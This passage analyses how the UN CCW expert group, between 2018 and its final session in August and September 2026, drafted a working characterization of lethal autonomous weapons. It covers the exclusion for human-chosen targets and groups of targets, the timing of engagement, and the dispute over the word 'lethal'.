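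Supporters of a definition gained some ground during 2018. In April, Gill recorded the view that the absence of an agreed definition should not stop the discussion. The version annexed to the final report kept this view but added that a definition would be "eventually essential". It also recorded that some delegations saw the lack of working samples and of a common understanding on a working definition as the key obstacle. The conclusions that the Group adopted by consensus include both positions without reconciling them.

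Delegates continued in the same way in March 2019, going through possible characteristics. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* describes one from a paper by Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg, which was the ability to run through a targeting cycle and apply lethal force without any human intervention. For systems that learn and adapt, one delegation wanted to add self-mobility, self-direction and self-determination. Such a list is easy to extend because adding a feature commits nobody to anything, but for the same reason it may never settle which weapons count as lethal autonomous weapons.

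Governments and campaigners supported describing the weapons' characteristics before defining them, but for opposite ends. The United States favoured this approach partly because it would not prejudice any later decision, including a decision to make no new rules. Russia also opposed new law, but disagreed with the United States about the need for a definition. By the count of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, about two dozen other states, most of them European, also saw no need for new law in April 2018. The campaign itself saw the characteristics as preparation for negotiations, which it said many states strongly wanted. In a March 2018 briefing, it urged governments to come to Geneva ready to elaborate the weapons' key characteristics (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). A government's preference for describing before defining is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants a treaty.

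### Scope and rules depend on each other

The Group's 2018 report contains two principles that are hard to combine. The Group agreed by consensus that a characterization or working definition should not "predetermine nor prejudge policy choices". In the annexed summary, some delegations said that "policy should drive definitions". The first principle requires a description that is neutral about what states will prohibit, while the second implies that states cannot sensibly decide what a definition covers without knowing its purpose. Both principles are reasonable, but combining them is circular, because the right scope depends on what states will prohibit, and what they are willing to prohibit depends on the scope.

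Suppose a navy relies on automatic guns to shoot down missiles. A treaty could have a broad scope, covering every weapon that selects and engages targets unaided, or a narrow one, covering only weapons that nobody can stop once launched. It could ban the weapons within its scope or attach conditions to their use. Of the four possible treaties, the navy objects only to the broad ban, which would take away its guns.

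If the Group asks the navy to settle the scope first, the navy will choose the narrow definition, which is safe for it whichever rule follows. A munition that searches for targets over a wide area for hours would then fall outside all the rules as long as it has an off switch. If the Group asks about the rule first, the navy will choose conditions instead of a ban, because conditions are safe for it whatever the scope. Nothing would then be banned, not even the unstoppable weapons that the navy never wanted. The navy might have accepted conditions on the broad class together with a ban on the narrow one, but it can't give that answer to either question.

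The two-tier approach offers that combination, so a government can accept a broad description without accepting a broad ban. Several delegations relied on this point on 31 August 2026, the first day of the Group's final session. According to the machine-generated transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France said the characterization should be broad and technology-neutral because it identified which systems a future instrument would cover without judging what should happen to them. Chile likewise said that including a system did not mean prohibiting it.

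Brazil endorsed the two-tier approach the same morning on behalf of 39 parties, which considered the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. They included France, which had rejected negotiations in 2018. France had also moved from a very narrow definition to a broad one, and the separation of scope from prohibition is plausibly part of the reason.

The approach reduces the circularity but does not remove it. The lower tier also imposes duties, and a navy may dislike conditions on its guns almost as much as a ban. Because the rules can still change after states agree on the scope, a narrow scope remains the safest choice for a cautious government. The practical solution is to draft the scope and the rules together and revise each in light of the other, which is roughly what the Group began doing in 2024.

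### From "definition" to "working characterization"

In its 2018 report the Group used "characterization" and "working definitions" as near equivalents. Its 2019 report added little on this point, and the conclusions of the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) do not describe the weapons at all. The conclusions do list options that delegations had discussed, including one that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL". The two-tier idea thus appeared in an agreed report before the Group could say what either tier would contain.

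The 2023 report went further on substance. According to Digital Watch's summary, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023), the Group concluded that anyone characterizing the weapons must consider how the technology might develop. It also agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, and that they must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. Agreement on these limits before the Group had defined the weapons counts against Russia's claim that progress would be difficult without a definition. It does not refute the claim entirely, because much of the 2023 text applies existing law, which binds states whatever they call the weapon, whereas a new prohibition would need to specify more precisely which weapons it covers.

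Later in 2023 the parties requested elements of an instrument, which had to describe the weapons they covered. The rolling text of July 2024 included such a description. In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36 welcomed this "working characterisation" as a useful basis for treaty negotiations and found it broadly in line with the scope the ICRC had proposed. The American argument of 2017, that a definition should serve a specific rule, now supported the campaigners, because there were draft rules for the description to serve.

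Each version came with reservations. The characterization in the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) opens with a phrase, still in square brackets, that limits it to the CCW and to "the purpose of these elements of an instrument". A government could accept it there without adopting it in its own military doctrine or in another forum. Varella reported from the September 2025 session that many delegations thought a working definition was enough for the Group and would leave the details to negotiations. They suggested that the clause on exclusions could be used if a government worried that the text might accidentally cover a particular weapon.

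The United States also changed its attitude. In 2017 it thought a working definition unnecessary, but on 31 August 2026 it said that agreeing on a characterization would be a tremendous advance. In its 2024 submission to the UN, it still favoured a definition based on the functions a machine performs and opposed "levels" of autonomy. The Group's description met both wishes, so the United States did not have to give up much.

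### The order of work in August 2026

When the final session opened, the Group had about thirty hours of meeting time left. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch, began with paragraph 25, and delegates spent most of the day on it. Their speeches contain the clearest statements of the disagreement about whether to settle the definition before the rules.

Pakistan made the fullest case for leaving the exact scope to negotiations. Its delegate said the paragraph was a characterization, not a definition. Because it did not prohibit or permit anything or impose any obligation, it did not have to be perfect before states could agree on anything else. Pakistan doubted that it could be perfect, because no instrument under the CCW had begun with a perfect description of its subject, and states refine such descriptions through negotiation and practice. Pakistan worried more that delegates searching for precision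 would narrow the text until it permanently excluded the weapons that most concerned them.

Switzerland called the paragraph a working characterization, not the final scope provision of a future instrument, and wanted to write that provision in negotiations the following year. According to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting, Ireland said it was futile to seek an exact characterization before negotiations because there was no time to find the precise language, if it existed at all. Mexico argued that the mandate covered only elements of an instrument, so further clarification could wait until states negotiated one. Bangladesh said it was not looking for perfection and feared that technology would overtake what the Group had already agreed. Cuba warned against turning the exercise into an end in itself or a way of avoiding a treaty.

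Norway argued that even a provisional text should be broad, because it is easier to narrow a definition later, once the rules take shape, than to widen it. The consensus rule lets any party block a change in either direction, but states that want a treaty will often accept an exclusion to save it, while a state that can do without a treaty has little reason to accept a wider scope. Norway's experience supports its view. It had already made what it called a big concession by accepting "identify" as a condition in addition to "select" and "engage", and it regarded the latest version as another step back.

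Czechia welcomed the word "characterization" and agreed that the text was not a legal definition, but it wanted more precision straight away. It feared that a loose description would automatically cover defensive systems that have very little time to react, such as air and missile defences and the active protection systems that shield vehicles from incoming fire. These systems protect civilians and infrastructure as well as soldiers. Czechia asked only for a boundary precise enough to avoid covering them by accident, even if it was not yet finished.

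China thought that too narrow a scope would leave loopholes and too wide a scope would hold back technology. It also wanted to exclude long-standing weapons that international law already regulated. It objected to a sentence under which a weapon can count as a LAWS even though a human has set the characteristics of its potential targets. China found the sentence vague, said that it might cover missiles whose use involves human intervention, and asked the Group to delete it. In den Bosch replied that removing parts of the paragraph would tear the text apart, and did not include the deletion in the changes presented that afternoon.

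In response to worries about defensive weapons, Norway said that including close-in guns would do no harm because they raise no particular concern about human control. It said the operative rules were the better place to deal with differences between systems. Norway is right if the rules turn out as it expected. Czechia could not know that they would, and its caution was reasonable for a state with defensive systems to protect, but it could also refuse consent later if the rules threatened those systems. A veto would be much less useful to a state that wanted to bring back an excluded weapon, because blocking the treaty would leave that weapon unregulated. A working text that is too broad is therefore less risky than one that is too narrow, at least while the negotiations stay under the consensus rule.

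India raised the concern about lawful technology. It pointed out that the "technological components" mentioned in the characterization have more peaceful uses than military ones, and it suggested a separate paragraph to protect civilian research. The Group had already affirmed in 2018 that its work should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. A separate paragraph would address the concern without requiring states to perfect the definition first.

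By then even Russia accepted the clause that left the characterization open to later changes, although it still wanted the text to mention lethality. But the delegations that called the wording provisional still treated it as important. Whatever the Group adopted would be the starting point for the next negotiators, and any party could then resist changing it. Mexico said that clarifications could wait, but then proposed deleting three words. Pakistan spent much of its speech on what would happen if the Group added the word "specific" before "group of targets", even though it had said that the text need not be watertight.

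## When a target chosen by a human takes a weapon out of scope

The word "specific" mattered to Pakistan because it was in a sentence that excludes weapons from the characterization. Under that sentence, which the Chair added in March 2026, a weapon is not a LAWS if the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack determine its specific target. Few delegations disputed the basic idea. A pilot who picks out one tank and fires a homing missile at it has personally made the choice that people worry about leaving to a machine. But people can choose one tank, a column of tanks or tanks in general, and they can do so seconds or days before the weapon strikes.

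### The drafts of 2024 to 2026

Sari (2026) traced the wording across drafts in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a University of Exeter working paper. The Group started from a 2019 conclusion that autonomy in the "identification, selection or engagement of a target" was an essential characteristic of the weapons.

| Draft | Functions the system performs | Main change |
| --- | --- | --- |
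| 28 August 2024 | "identify, select and engage" | Also covers systems that support these tasks |
| 8 November 2024 | "identify and/or select, and engage" | Drops the words on support |
| 12 May 2025 | "select and engage" | Treats identifying as part of selecting |
| 5 September 2025 | "identify, select and engage" | Defines identification |
| 18 December 2025 | The same three | Drops the definition and keeps a clause on target parameters |
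| 5 March 2026 | The same three | Excludes systems when personnel choose "the specific target(s)" |
| 5 June 2026 | The same three | Extends the exclusion to a "group of targets" |
| 31 August 2026 | The same three | Requires personnel to determine the moment of engagement too |

The first rolling text appeared in July 2024. The August version, read literally, covered a targeting aid that only proposes targets, because such an aid supports the three tasks. The wording stayed that broad for about ten weeks.

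The choice of connecting word mattered as much as the choice of verbs. If a definition joins the functions with "and", a weapon falls out of scope when a human keeps any one of them, even if that person only approves whatever the machine proposes. After the first session of 2025, the Chair, Robert in den Bosch, recorded that supporters of "and/or" feared loopholes, while supporters of "and" feared that "and/or" would restrict weapons that armies already used lawfully. Every draft since December 2025 has used "and".

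### Who has to do the identifying

A weapon that finds its own targets works from a target profile, which Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) describes as the set of conditions under which the system will apply force. A profile for tanks might combine a certain size and heat pattern. People normally write the profile before launch, and the weapon then compares it with what its sensors detect.

"Identify" can mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, or creating the profile. In the first sense, many existing weapons identify targets. The Israeli Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, compares the signals it picks up with a library of hostile ones and attacks any match without human approval, as Sari explains. In the second sense, the Harpy does not identify targets, because people compiled its library. Hardly any weapon in service would meet that definition, and a treaty that used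 it would regulate only weapons that create their own target profiles.

Sari found that delegates in the Group's debates used "identify" in five ways: for matching an object to a profile, drawing up the profile, detecting that an object is there, confirming that an object is the one intended target, and judging that something is legally a military objective. In den Bosch tried to avoid the problem in May 2025 by deleting the word. He reasoned that a system normally has to identify a target before it can select it, so "select" already included the earlier step. At the September session many delegations supported the shorter formula, but others replied that armies treat identification and selection as separate phases, and that merging them blurred the line between LAWS and other weapons.

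The ICRC then offered a compromise, which the Chair set out in a paper. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025) dates the paper to 5 September. The compromise restored the word "identify" but defined it. A system would identify a target when it "scans an environment for potential targets" and compares what it finds with a profile set in advance. Under a second sentence, a system would still fall within the characterization if a human set the targets or the profile.

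This was a concession by the ICRC, whose own definition had long treated identifying as part of selecting. In exchange, the text would have ruled out the reading that the machine must create the profile. The December draft restored the word but not the definition, and added a shorter clause keeping a system in scope even if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

In March 2026 some delegations welcomed "identify" as closer to how armies work and to the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Others thought the clause on parameters was too broad because it could cover fire-and-forget and homing missiles. In den Bosch added the exclusion sentence during that session. Norway had come to accept "identify" because of the clause on parameters, which the new sentence weakened.

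The June draft largely settles the argument over who creates the profile, even without a definition. The first sentence of its subparagraph (a) keeps a system in scope when people have determined, through design, programming or other means, "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". A government could therefore hardly argue that its weapon is out of scope because engineers wrote the profile. On 31 August South Africa proposed that a system must "positively" identify its target to count as a LAWS, hoping to add certainty about reliability and accountability. Norway pointed out that a weapon too crude to identify anything reliably would then fall outside the characterization, although it is more worrying than an accurate one.

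Sari would return to "select and engage" and interpret selection broadly. Sari argues that people and machines share both tasks in any realistic weapon, so it matters more which tasks people complete before activation and which they leave to the machine. The 2026 debate supports this, because by then delegates were arguing less about the verbs than about subparagraph (a). But the shorter formula would not have prevented that argument, because delegates would still have had to decide how exact a human's choice must be before the machine no longer counts as selecting.

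### Weapons in several parts

An autonomous weapon can consist of several separate objects. For example, a radar on one truck can find a target, software in a command post can select it, and a launcher several kilometres away can fire. The December draft covered such arrangements with the phrase "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The June draft moved "functionally integrated" so that it described only the components.

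Several governments disliked the phrase for different reasons, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning of 31 August. Russia, which wanted a narrower text on other points, insisted that the characterization cover systems whose parts sit in separate units, but it would accept other wording that did this. Israel feared that, because modern weapons use a great deal of outside information, a loose phrase could make every source of it part of the weapon. It proposed covering only "integral" components. The United States wanted the text to make clear that the functions were integrated and that the system as a whole did the targeting. In the afternoon, Australia said it understood that nobody intended the text to cover decision-support systems that merely supply information to a LAWS.

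In den Bosch replaced the phrase with components "that operate together", which he thought meant the same and would be easier to translate. Most delegations that commented could accept the change. Pakistan accepted it on the understanding that it included components in separate units, while the United Arab Emirates found the old wording more precise. The new wording leaves Israel's question partly open because it doesn't specify how closely the components must work together. A satellite that supplied last month's map and a radar that supplies a target's live position both work with the launcher in some sense.

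### A group of specific targets, or a specific group

The exclusion sentence of March 2026 applied when personnel chose "the specific target(s)". The June draft changed this to "the specific target or group of targets". Then in den Bosch proposed in August to add a second "specific", making the phrase "specific group of targets". He called the change stylistic, saying he had always meant "specific" to apply to both.

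Armies have a practical reason to speak of groups of targets. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) described guided munitions in which a carrier flies to a concentration of vehicles selected by human operators and releases smaller munitions above it, each of which selects its own vehicle to hit. The US Army's ATACMS missile was meant to deliver six such anti-armour munitions to a range of 190 miles. The Pentagon's directive already allows an operator of a semi-autonomous weapon to select a "specific target group", so the June wording brought the Group's text closer to American practice.

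Pakistan objected that soldiers usually determine a group by its characteristics. If "vehicles with this heat pattern" counts as a specific group, then an officer who has only approved a target profile has also determined a group. The second sentence of subparagraph (a) would then take out of scope a weapon that the first sentence had kept in. Pakistan warned that the characterization would cover very little and would exclude the case that had worried the Group most, a munition sent against a category of objects over a wide area for a long time. Pakistan preferred to return to the March wording. Failing that, it asked the Group to record that a group determined solely by characteristics was not a specific group.

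The ICRC made the same point using tanks as an example. If an operator selects "tanks" and the weapon finds and attacks a particular one, the weapon has chosen the target, and the ICRC was certain that such a system belonged in the characterization. But a reader could take "tanks" to be the group that the operator determined. The ICRC therefore wanted to move the word "specific" so that the text read "group of specific targets". It reasoned that IHL allows attacks only on specific military objectives, so each target in the group must be a specific military objective, however close together the targets are. Switzerland, Norway, Austria, Panama, Colombia and Bangladesh were among those that preferred this wording. Switzerland gave all the tanks in a populated area over an extended period as an example of a group that was too broad.

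In den Bosch refused to move the word. He said that if a human has specified every member of a group, the text can refer to several targets, and "group" adds nothing. Japan and South Korea agreed with him. The argument is correct, but the ICRC's supporters wanted a human to specify every member. So Mexico proposed to exclude a system only when personnel determine "the specific target or targets", which Austria and Switzerland were willing to accept. Under Mexico's wording, the missile that scatters small munitions over a column would become a LAWS unless someone had assigned each vehicle as a target. The dispute over word order was therefore about whether a human has to choose each vehicle or only the column.

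Russia accepted the Chair's order as a compromise and rejected the ICRC's. According to the machine-generated transcript, its reason was that a whole group could otherwise count as the target, without the system having to acquire each member. That sounds more like an objection to the Chair's version, and Brazil later counted Russia among the supporters of the ICRC's version. Delegates evidently found the difference hard to follow. Türkiye took a clearer position, saying it would discuss drafting refinements only if the Group kept the exclusion in full, for groups as well as single targets.

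Israel had the opposite concern, that the first sentence would cancel the second, because determining "a set of potential targets" sounded too much like choosing targets. It asked for "a set of characteristics of potential targets" instead. That wording would have distinguished more clearly between describing a kind of object and selecting actual ones, and it might also have helped Pakistan. Norway said the relation between the two sentences was not entirely clear but was content to leave it to later work.

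### A target chosen days earlier

Brazil raised a problem that reordering the words could not solve. It understood the exclusion as meant for fire-and-forget missiles, which fly for such a short time that the crew has a fair idea of what will be there when the missile arrives. A loitering munition can also have a single target chosen by a human, but it may search for hours or even days. A military truck that stood alone when the operator chose it may be parked in a crowded market when the munition finds it. The weapon still falls outside the characterization because the operator determined the specific target, even though the machine controls when it strikes. Brazil was especially concerned about munitions designed to attack people.

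It proposed that a system should be excluded only if personnel also determine "the time and circumstances of the engagement". Ireland supported this, arguing that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the farther it travels. In den Bosch adopted part of the idea that afternoon by adding the words "and the moment of engagement".

Because of the word "and", personnel would have to determine both the target and the moment. Pakistan called this the most important improvement in the text. It offered to drop its request about word order if the Chair confirmed that both conditions had to be met, but he did not address the point in his reply, according to the United Nations transcript. Nigeria worried that the words might widen the exclusion, but they would narrow it, since a second condition makes it harder to satisfy.

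Türkiye complained that the new wording narrowed the exclusion, so that fire-and-forget weapons and loitering munitions with a target chosen by a human would count as LAWS. Singapore gave the practical reason that someone who fires a torpedo at a moving ship cannot know in advance exactly when it will hit. India made the same point about cruise missiles, and the United Kingdom made it about precision-guided munitions.

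These objections are sound as far as the word "moment" goes, and even Brazil did not insist on it. Delegates suggested several replacements:

- **"Circumstances of engagement":** The United Kingdom proposed this, and Brazil, France, Ukraine and New Zealand preferred it to "moment". India asked what the phrase meant and where it came from.
- **"Anticipated or general circumstances":** South Korea doubted that anyone could determine the precise circumstances on a battlefield with many moving parts.
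- **"The timing of the attack":** The United States wanted personnel to consider timing actively without having to fix the exact moment.

Bangladesh noticed that a test based on timing also has a weakness. An officer who authorises a strike "at some point this week" has arguably determined the time, but the machine still chooses the hour. The word "circumstances" works better for the truck in the market, because the crowd matters more than the time, but it is vaguer. At the end of the day, in den Bosch thought the choice was between the British and American phrases.

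India and Singapore would have preferred to deal with time in the operational paragraphs, where limits can be more detailed and where the draft already restricted how long and over what area a LAWS may operate. But those limits apply only to LAWS, so they would not cover a waiting munition that the exclusion had taken out of scope. New Zealand asked delegations not to read the exclusion as an exemption from relevant safeguards, which is hard to reconcile with safeguards written only for LAWS.

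### The paragraph of 4 September

In den Bosch circulated a revised report on 3 September but asked delegates not to discuss paragraph 25, because he was still thinking about it and it might change. The Group adopted the paragraph the following evening as part of its final report, which UNODA (2026) lists as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Shortly before the adoption, he displayed the text and read out several understandings on which, he said, the Group had proceeded. The United Nations transcript of that session shows how he meant each part to work.

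The chapeau, or opening sentence, describes what a system "is capable of" doing. In den Bosch said that these words govern everything after them, and that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's primary function matters. Subparagraph (a) covers human choice. A system stays in scope when a human sets potential targets or their characteristics, but not when the personnel responsible for the attack determine the specific target or a "specific group of targets". Subparagraph (b) covers effects, and under it a weapon is not excluded just because a particular use kills nobody. In den Bosch asked delegates to read it together with the chapeau. Subparagraph (c) leaves the description open to future understandings. Türkiye relied on it the same evening when it said for the record that it regarded the paragraph as merely descriptive.

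The most detailed understanding concerned groups. According to in den Bosch, a specific group is one that the personnel planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If the system decides what to attack within a category or class, the first sentence applies and the system remains a LAWS. This is close to the understanding Pakistan had requested on 31 August, and it answers the ICRC's example of tanks. But the ICRC did not get everything it wanted, because a formation can count as a specific group even if nobody has picked out each vehicle in it.

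Some orders, such as one to attack "the armoured vehicles in this valley", fall between a formation and a class. If a drone has filmed twelve of them parking there, the personnel have probably identified a formation, but if they only expect some to drive through, they have described a class and an area. If three more vehicles join the twelve overnight, it is unclear whether the munition may strike them as part of the group.

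### One munition on three missions

One weapon used on three missions illustrates the effect of the drafts. Suppose an army's munition stores a target profile for tanks and attacks without asking for approval. On the first mission, the army sends it to search a wide area for any tank. On the second, officers have located one formation, and the munition picks a tank within it. On the third, officers have chosen a particular tank, and the munition waits two days for it to appear. The classifications below follow from the drafts' wording, and governments could contest several of them.

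| Wording | Any tank in a wide area | One identified formation | One chosen tank, after two days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 September 2025 | LAWS | LAWS | Probably LAWS |
| 18 December 2025 | LAWS | LAWS | Arguable |
| 5 March 2026 | LAWS | LAWS, unless personnel chose each tank | Not LAWS |
| 5 June 2026 | Disputed | Not LAWS | Not LAWS |
| ICRC's word order, August 2026 | LAWS | LAWS, unless personnel specified each tank | Not LAWS |
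| Chair's text, 31 August 2026 | LAWS, on the Chair's reading | LAWS, unless personnel also fixed the moment | LAWS |
| Chair's understandings, 4 September 2026 | LAWS | Not LAWS | Not LAWS |

The September 2025 text was the broadest because it kept a system in scope even when an operator had set the specific target. The December draft mentioned only the target's parameters. It covered the third mission only if a munition "selects" a target when it can strike just one particular tank. Sari thinks it does not, because selecting means choosing between alternatives.

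Changes to the text made the most difference to the munition sent at the formation of tanks. Until March 2026 it was a LAWS because it chose among the tanks, but from June the officers' choice of the formation was enough to exclude it from the definition. From March 2026 on, only the words about the time of engagement changed the result for the third mission. The understandings of 4 September cover who determines the target but not when, so the last row assumes that the choice of target is enough. If personnel must also determine the timing or the circumstances, the waiting munition becomes a LAWS again, and the munition sent at the formation may too.

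The table also shows that the same munition can be a LAWS on one mission and an ordinary guided weapon on another, depending on its orders. This is hard to reconcile with a chapeau about what a system can do. A lawyer who reviews the munition before the army buys it cannot know which orders it will receive, and would presumably have to treat it as a LAWS because it could be sent on the first kind of mission. An officer in the field could still claim the exclusion for a particular attack.

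### How much the Chair's statement counts

Pakistan and the ICRC cared most about the wide-area mission. Its place in the table depends partly on what in den Bosch said before the adoption, because his explanation rules out a class of targets and the words "specific group of targets" alone do not.

The Chair's statement has no formal legal role for now, because the report is not a treaty, but it is good evidence of what delegates thought they were accepting. The Chair invited comments after reading it, and only Türkiye spoke, addressing the open character of paragraph 25 and other parts of the report. Nobody in that session disputed his account of groups. But silence late on the last day is weaker evidence than express agreement, and a government could later say that it had accepted the paragraph but not the Chair's explanation of it.

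The statement could matter more if a future protocol used the same words. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an interpreter begins with the ordinary meaning of the terms, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. The interpreter may use records of the negotiations as a supplementary aid, to confirm a meaning or to settle one that is still ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The Chair's explanation would most likely belong to those records, and "specific group" is ambiguous enough for it to be useful. The explanation would carry more weight if all the parties expressly agreed to it when they concluded the protocol, because the Convention treats such an agreement as part of the treaty's context. If negotiators changed the sentence, the explanation would carry much less weight. A state that wants to ensure that "tanks" never counts as a specific group would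 do better to have the protocol expressly exclude classes of targets.

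## The word "lethal" and the choice between design and capability

Besides weapons whose targets a human chooses, some governments wanted the characterization to exclude weapons that cannot kill people, or that were not designed to. They relied on the word "lethal" in "lethal autonomous weapons systems", which has been part of the talks from the start.

Digital Watch records that the CCW's parties used the phrase "lethal autonomous weapons" in 2013, when they asked for the first informal meetings of experts. The Group later included it in its name, and the 2023 mandate to draft elements of an instrument repeated it without defining "lethal". The missing definition mattered little while delegates were only discussing the subject. Once they began drafting, lethality could become a condition that a weapon had to meet to be covered.

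Delegates also meant different things by "lethal". A weapon might be lethal because it can kill, because it kills someone in a particular attack, or because its makers built it to kill. A missile built to destroy radars can kill people, but it may hit a radar with nobody nearby, and killing was not its makers' main purpose. Whether it is a LAWS depends on which meaning the text adopts.

### Who wanted the word

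According to Varella's *Make It or Break It* (2025), delegations at the September 2025 session were fairly clearly divided over whether to speak of LAWS or simply of autonomous weapons systems. By 31 August 2026, the draft already contained "lethal", and the question was whether the opening sentence should mention lethality again, as a feature of the attack. Six of the word's eight earlier supporters wanted it to. The table combines Varella's account with the machine-generated United Nations transcripts of that day. Its lists are incomplete because many delegations did not address the point.

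| Position | September 2025, on the word "lethal" | 31 August 2026, on lethality in the opening sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In favour | China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Ukraine, United States | China, India, Israel, Russia, South Korea, United States |
| Could accept it | | Australia, France, Sweden, Ukraine; Pakistan on conditions |
| Against, or saw no need | Brazil, Bulgaria, El Salvador, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, Panama, Peru, Philippines, Sweden, Switzerland | Austria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Cuba, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, Norway, Panama, Peru, Senegal, Switzerland, United Arab Emirates |

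Sweden's move from one row to another shows that a government could dislike the word and still accept it for the sake of agreement. Similarly, Austria thought "lethal" was unnecessary in the title but had always been flexible about it, and objected only when the word might narrow the scope.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of including the word "lethal" appealed first to the Group's mandate. Russia said that without a reference to lethality, the characterization would also cover attacks that damage infrastructure but kill nobody, and that this went beyond what the parties had asked the Group to consider. China said that including weapons outside the category would dilute the discussion.

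The mandate is weaker support for including lethality in the definition than it appears, because it names the subject of the talks. A weapon that destroys an empty bridge can also still be lethal in the ordinary sense. India, which wanted lethality in the text, pointed to a passage in the Group's 2018 report under which the word in the mandate does not affect the rules on the conduct of hostilities, which protect civilian objects as well as lives.

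The other argument for the word "lethal" was that it kept the focus on weapons whose core function is to kill people. China wanted to regulate those weapons, and worried that the rules would otherwise also cover systems that might kill someone only in extreme circumstances, such as an autonomous system for marking targets or lighting up a battlefield, which could conceivably hit a person.

Opponents replied that IHL does not sort weapons by whether they kill. Panama gave the example of a civilian who survives an attack by an autonomous weapon but loses a limb. The law protects that person from injury as well as death, so Panama saw no reason for the characterization to depend on which of the two a weapon causes. Cuba added that a nonlethal system can still cause unnecessary suffering, which IHL prohibits. The CCW's own fourth protocol, for example, bans lasers that blind people without killing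 them.

Norway raised the more practical objection that if "lethal" describes an effect, nobody can tell whether a weapon is a LAWS until it has been fired and someone has checked whether it killed anyone. A lawyer reviewing a weapon before purchase could not apply that test. Norway thought the word could at most describe a capacity, and that its place in the title already gave readers enough guidance.

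When others complained that IHL does not define lethality, Ukraine reasonably replied that the law leaves many terms undefined, including "violence", and that people apply them case by case with common sense. This argument better supports keeping "lethal" in a title than making lethality a condition of the definition, because a condition would leave each government to judge whether its own weapons were lethal.

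### A definition, then subparagraph (b)

In den Bosch first tried to settle the matter by keeping the word and defining it. The rolling text before the September 2025 session included the definition "Lethal refers to the capacity to cause death to a person". Under a second sentence, a weapon still counted as a LAWS even if someone used it without causing death, for instance to destroy objects or cause injury.

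This definition ruled out the reading Norway objected to, since a weapon has the capacity to kill before anyone fires it. But it also made that capacity an explicit requirement. Later that week, the Chair shortened the passage to the point about uses that do not result in loss of life. France afterwards called the attempt to define lethality a failure, and repeated in August 2026 that it did not want a definition because IHL contained none.

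The GGE on LAWS rolling text of 18 December 2025 does not define lethality. Its subparagraph (b) provides that a system is not excluded from the characterization merely because people can use it "in a way that does not result in loss of life", and again gives damage to objects and injury as examples. Human Rights Watch welcomed the subparagraph, which removed much of the effect of the word "lethal", but still recommended deleting the word from the characterization.

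Subparagraph (b) is about how people use a LAWS, so it assumes that the weapon already is one. A lethal weapon stays in scope even on an occasion when it kills nobody, but it is much less clear that the provision covers a weapon unable to kill anyone. Italy read it as covering systems that are lethal by nature, whatever their use on a given day. Senegal asked whether the Group should exclude autonomous systems just because they lacked lethal force. In den Bosch answered that (b) included them, but the wording supports Italy's reading better than his.

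### "With lethal force"

On the morning of 31 August 2026, India, Israel and the United States asked for the opening sentence to say that a LAWS engages a target "with lethal force". India insisted on these words and offered to give up subparagraph (b) in return. South Korea wanted to add them and leave (b) unchanged. Russia preferred "causing death to a person", which it called a mandatory element.

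That afternoon, Robert in den Bosch added "with lethal force" to the text and kept provision (b). He explained that some delegations could not accept the paragraph without the phrase, and that (b) protected those that feared it. The United Nations transcript shows that most of the afternoon's speakers returned to whether the two provisions contradicted each other.

The phrase "with lethal force" does not have to contradict (b). If it describes the kind of force a system can apply, a weapon may have that capacity and still be used only against empty vehicles. South Korea and Australia explained the text this way. Pakistan was willing to consider the phrase on the same understanding, but only if (b) stayed, because otherwise a system's status would depend on the outcome of each attack. If the phrase describes what happens in an attack, however, it does contradict (b). The Chair's draft made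 this second reading easier by also dropping the word "can", so that the components now operated together "to identify, select and engage a target with lethal force".

Panama asked supporters of the phrase "lethal force" to explain what it meant, and even Russia shared the question. Russia proposed "with lethal consequences" or "with a lethal impact" instead, which would have drawn more attention to results. In den Bosch offered a definition from criminal law, under which lethal force is force that a reasonable person would consider likely to cause death or serious bodily injury. That would cover Panama's civilian and probably an autonomous blinding laser, but he did not put the definition in the text. Niger suggested that the Group could decide whether the term included serious injury.

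Switzerland asked what "lethal force" was meant to exclude, and proposed saying only "with force". Brazil and Peru could support this, New Zealand saw it as a possible middle ground, and the United States was open to it. Brazil had also suggested "physical force", which would exclude systems used in war that have no physical effects. Brazil's wording would probably exclude a device that jams a drone's radio, but would include one that catches the drone in a net. "Lethal force" would also exclude the net, assuming it could not seriously hurt anyone.

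If "lethal" described a capability, adding it would probably exclude fewer weapons than its opponents feared, because few weapons are as harmless as the net. That also weakens the case for adding it, and its supporters gave hardly any examples of weapons that it needed to exclude. China's lighting system comes closest, but a system that might hit someone by accident is not obviously one that can select a target and engage it with lethal force. By the evening the Chair had doubts about "physical force" and saw the choice as between "with lethal force" and "with force".

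### "Designed to" or "capable of"

A test based on design would change the scope far more. The December draft covered systems that "can" identify, select and engage a target. On 31 August Israel and India preferred "designed to". Israel argued that a weapon's intended use is central to defining and reviewing it, and that the CCW's protocols already use design language. These are reasonable arguments, since almost any object can be used to kill, and a definition based on design keeps the focus on the uses an army plans.

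But design intent is hard to establish from outside. Norway called it a fickle thing to prove, because the makers of most weapons aim for a physical effect that armies can use for several purposes. The government that orders a weapon also writes its specification, so it can describe a gun for shooting people as a gun for protecting a perimeter, and other governments will rarely see the documents that might contradict it. Switzerland warned that "designed to" would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose.

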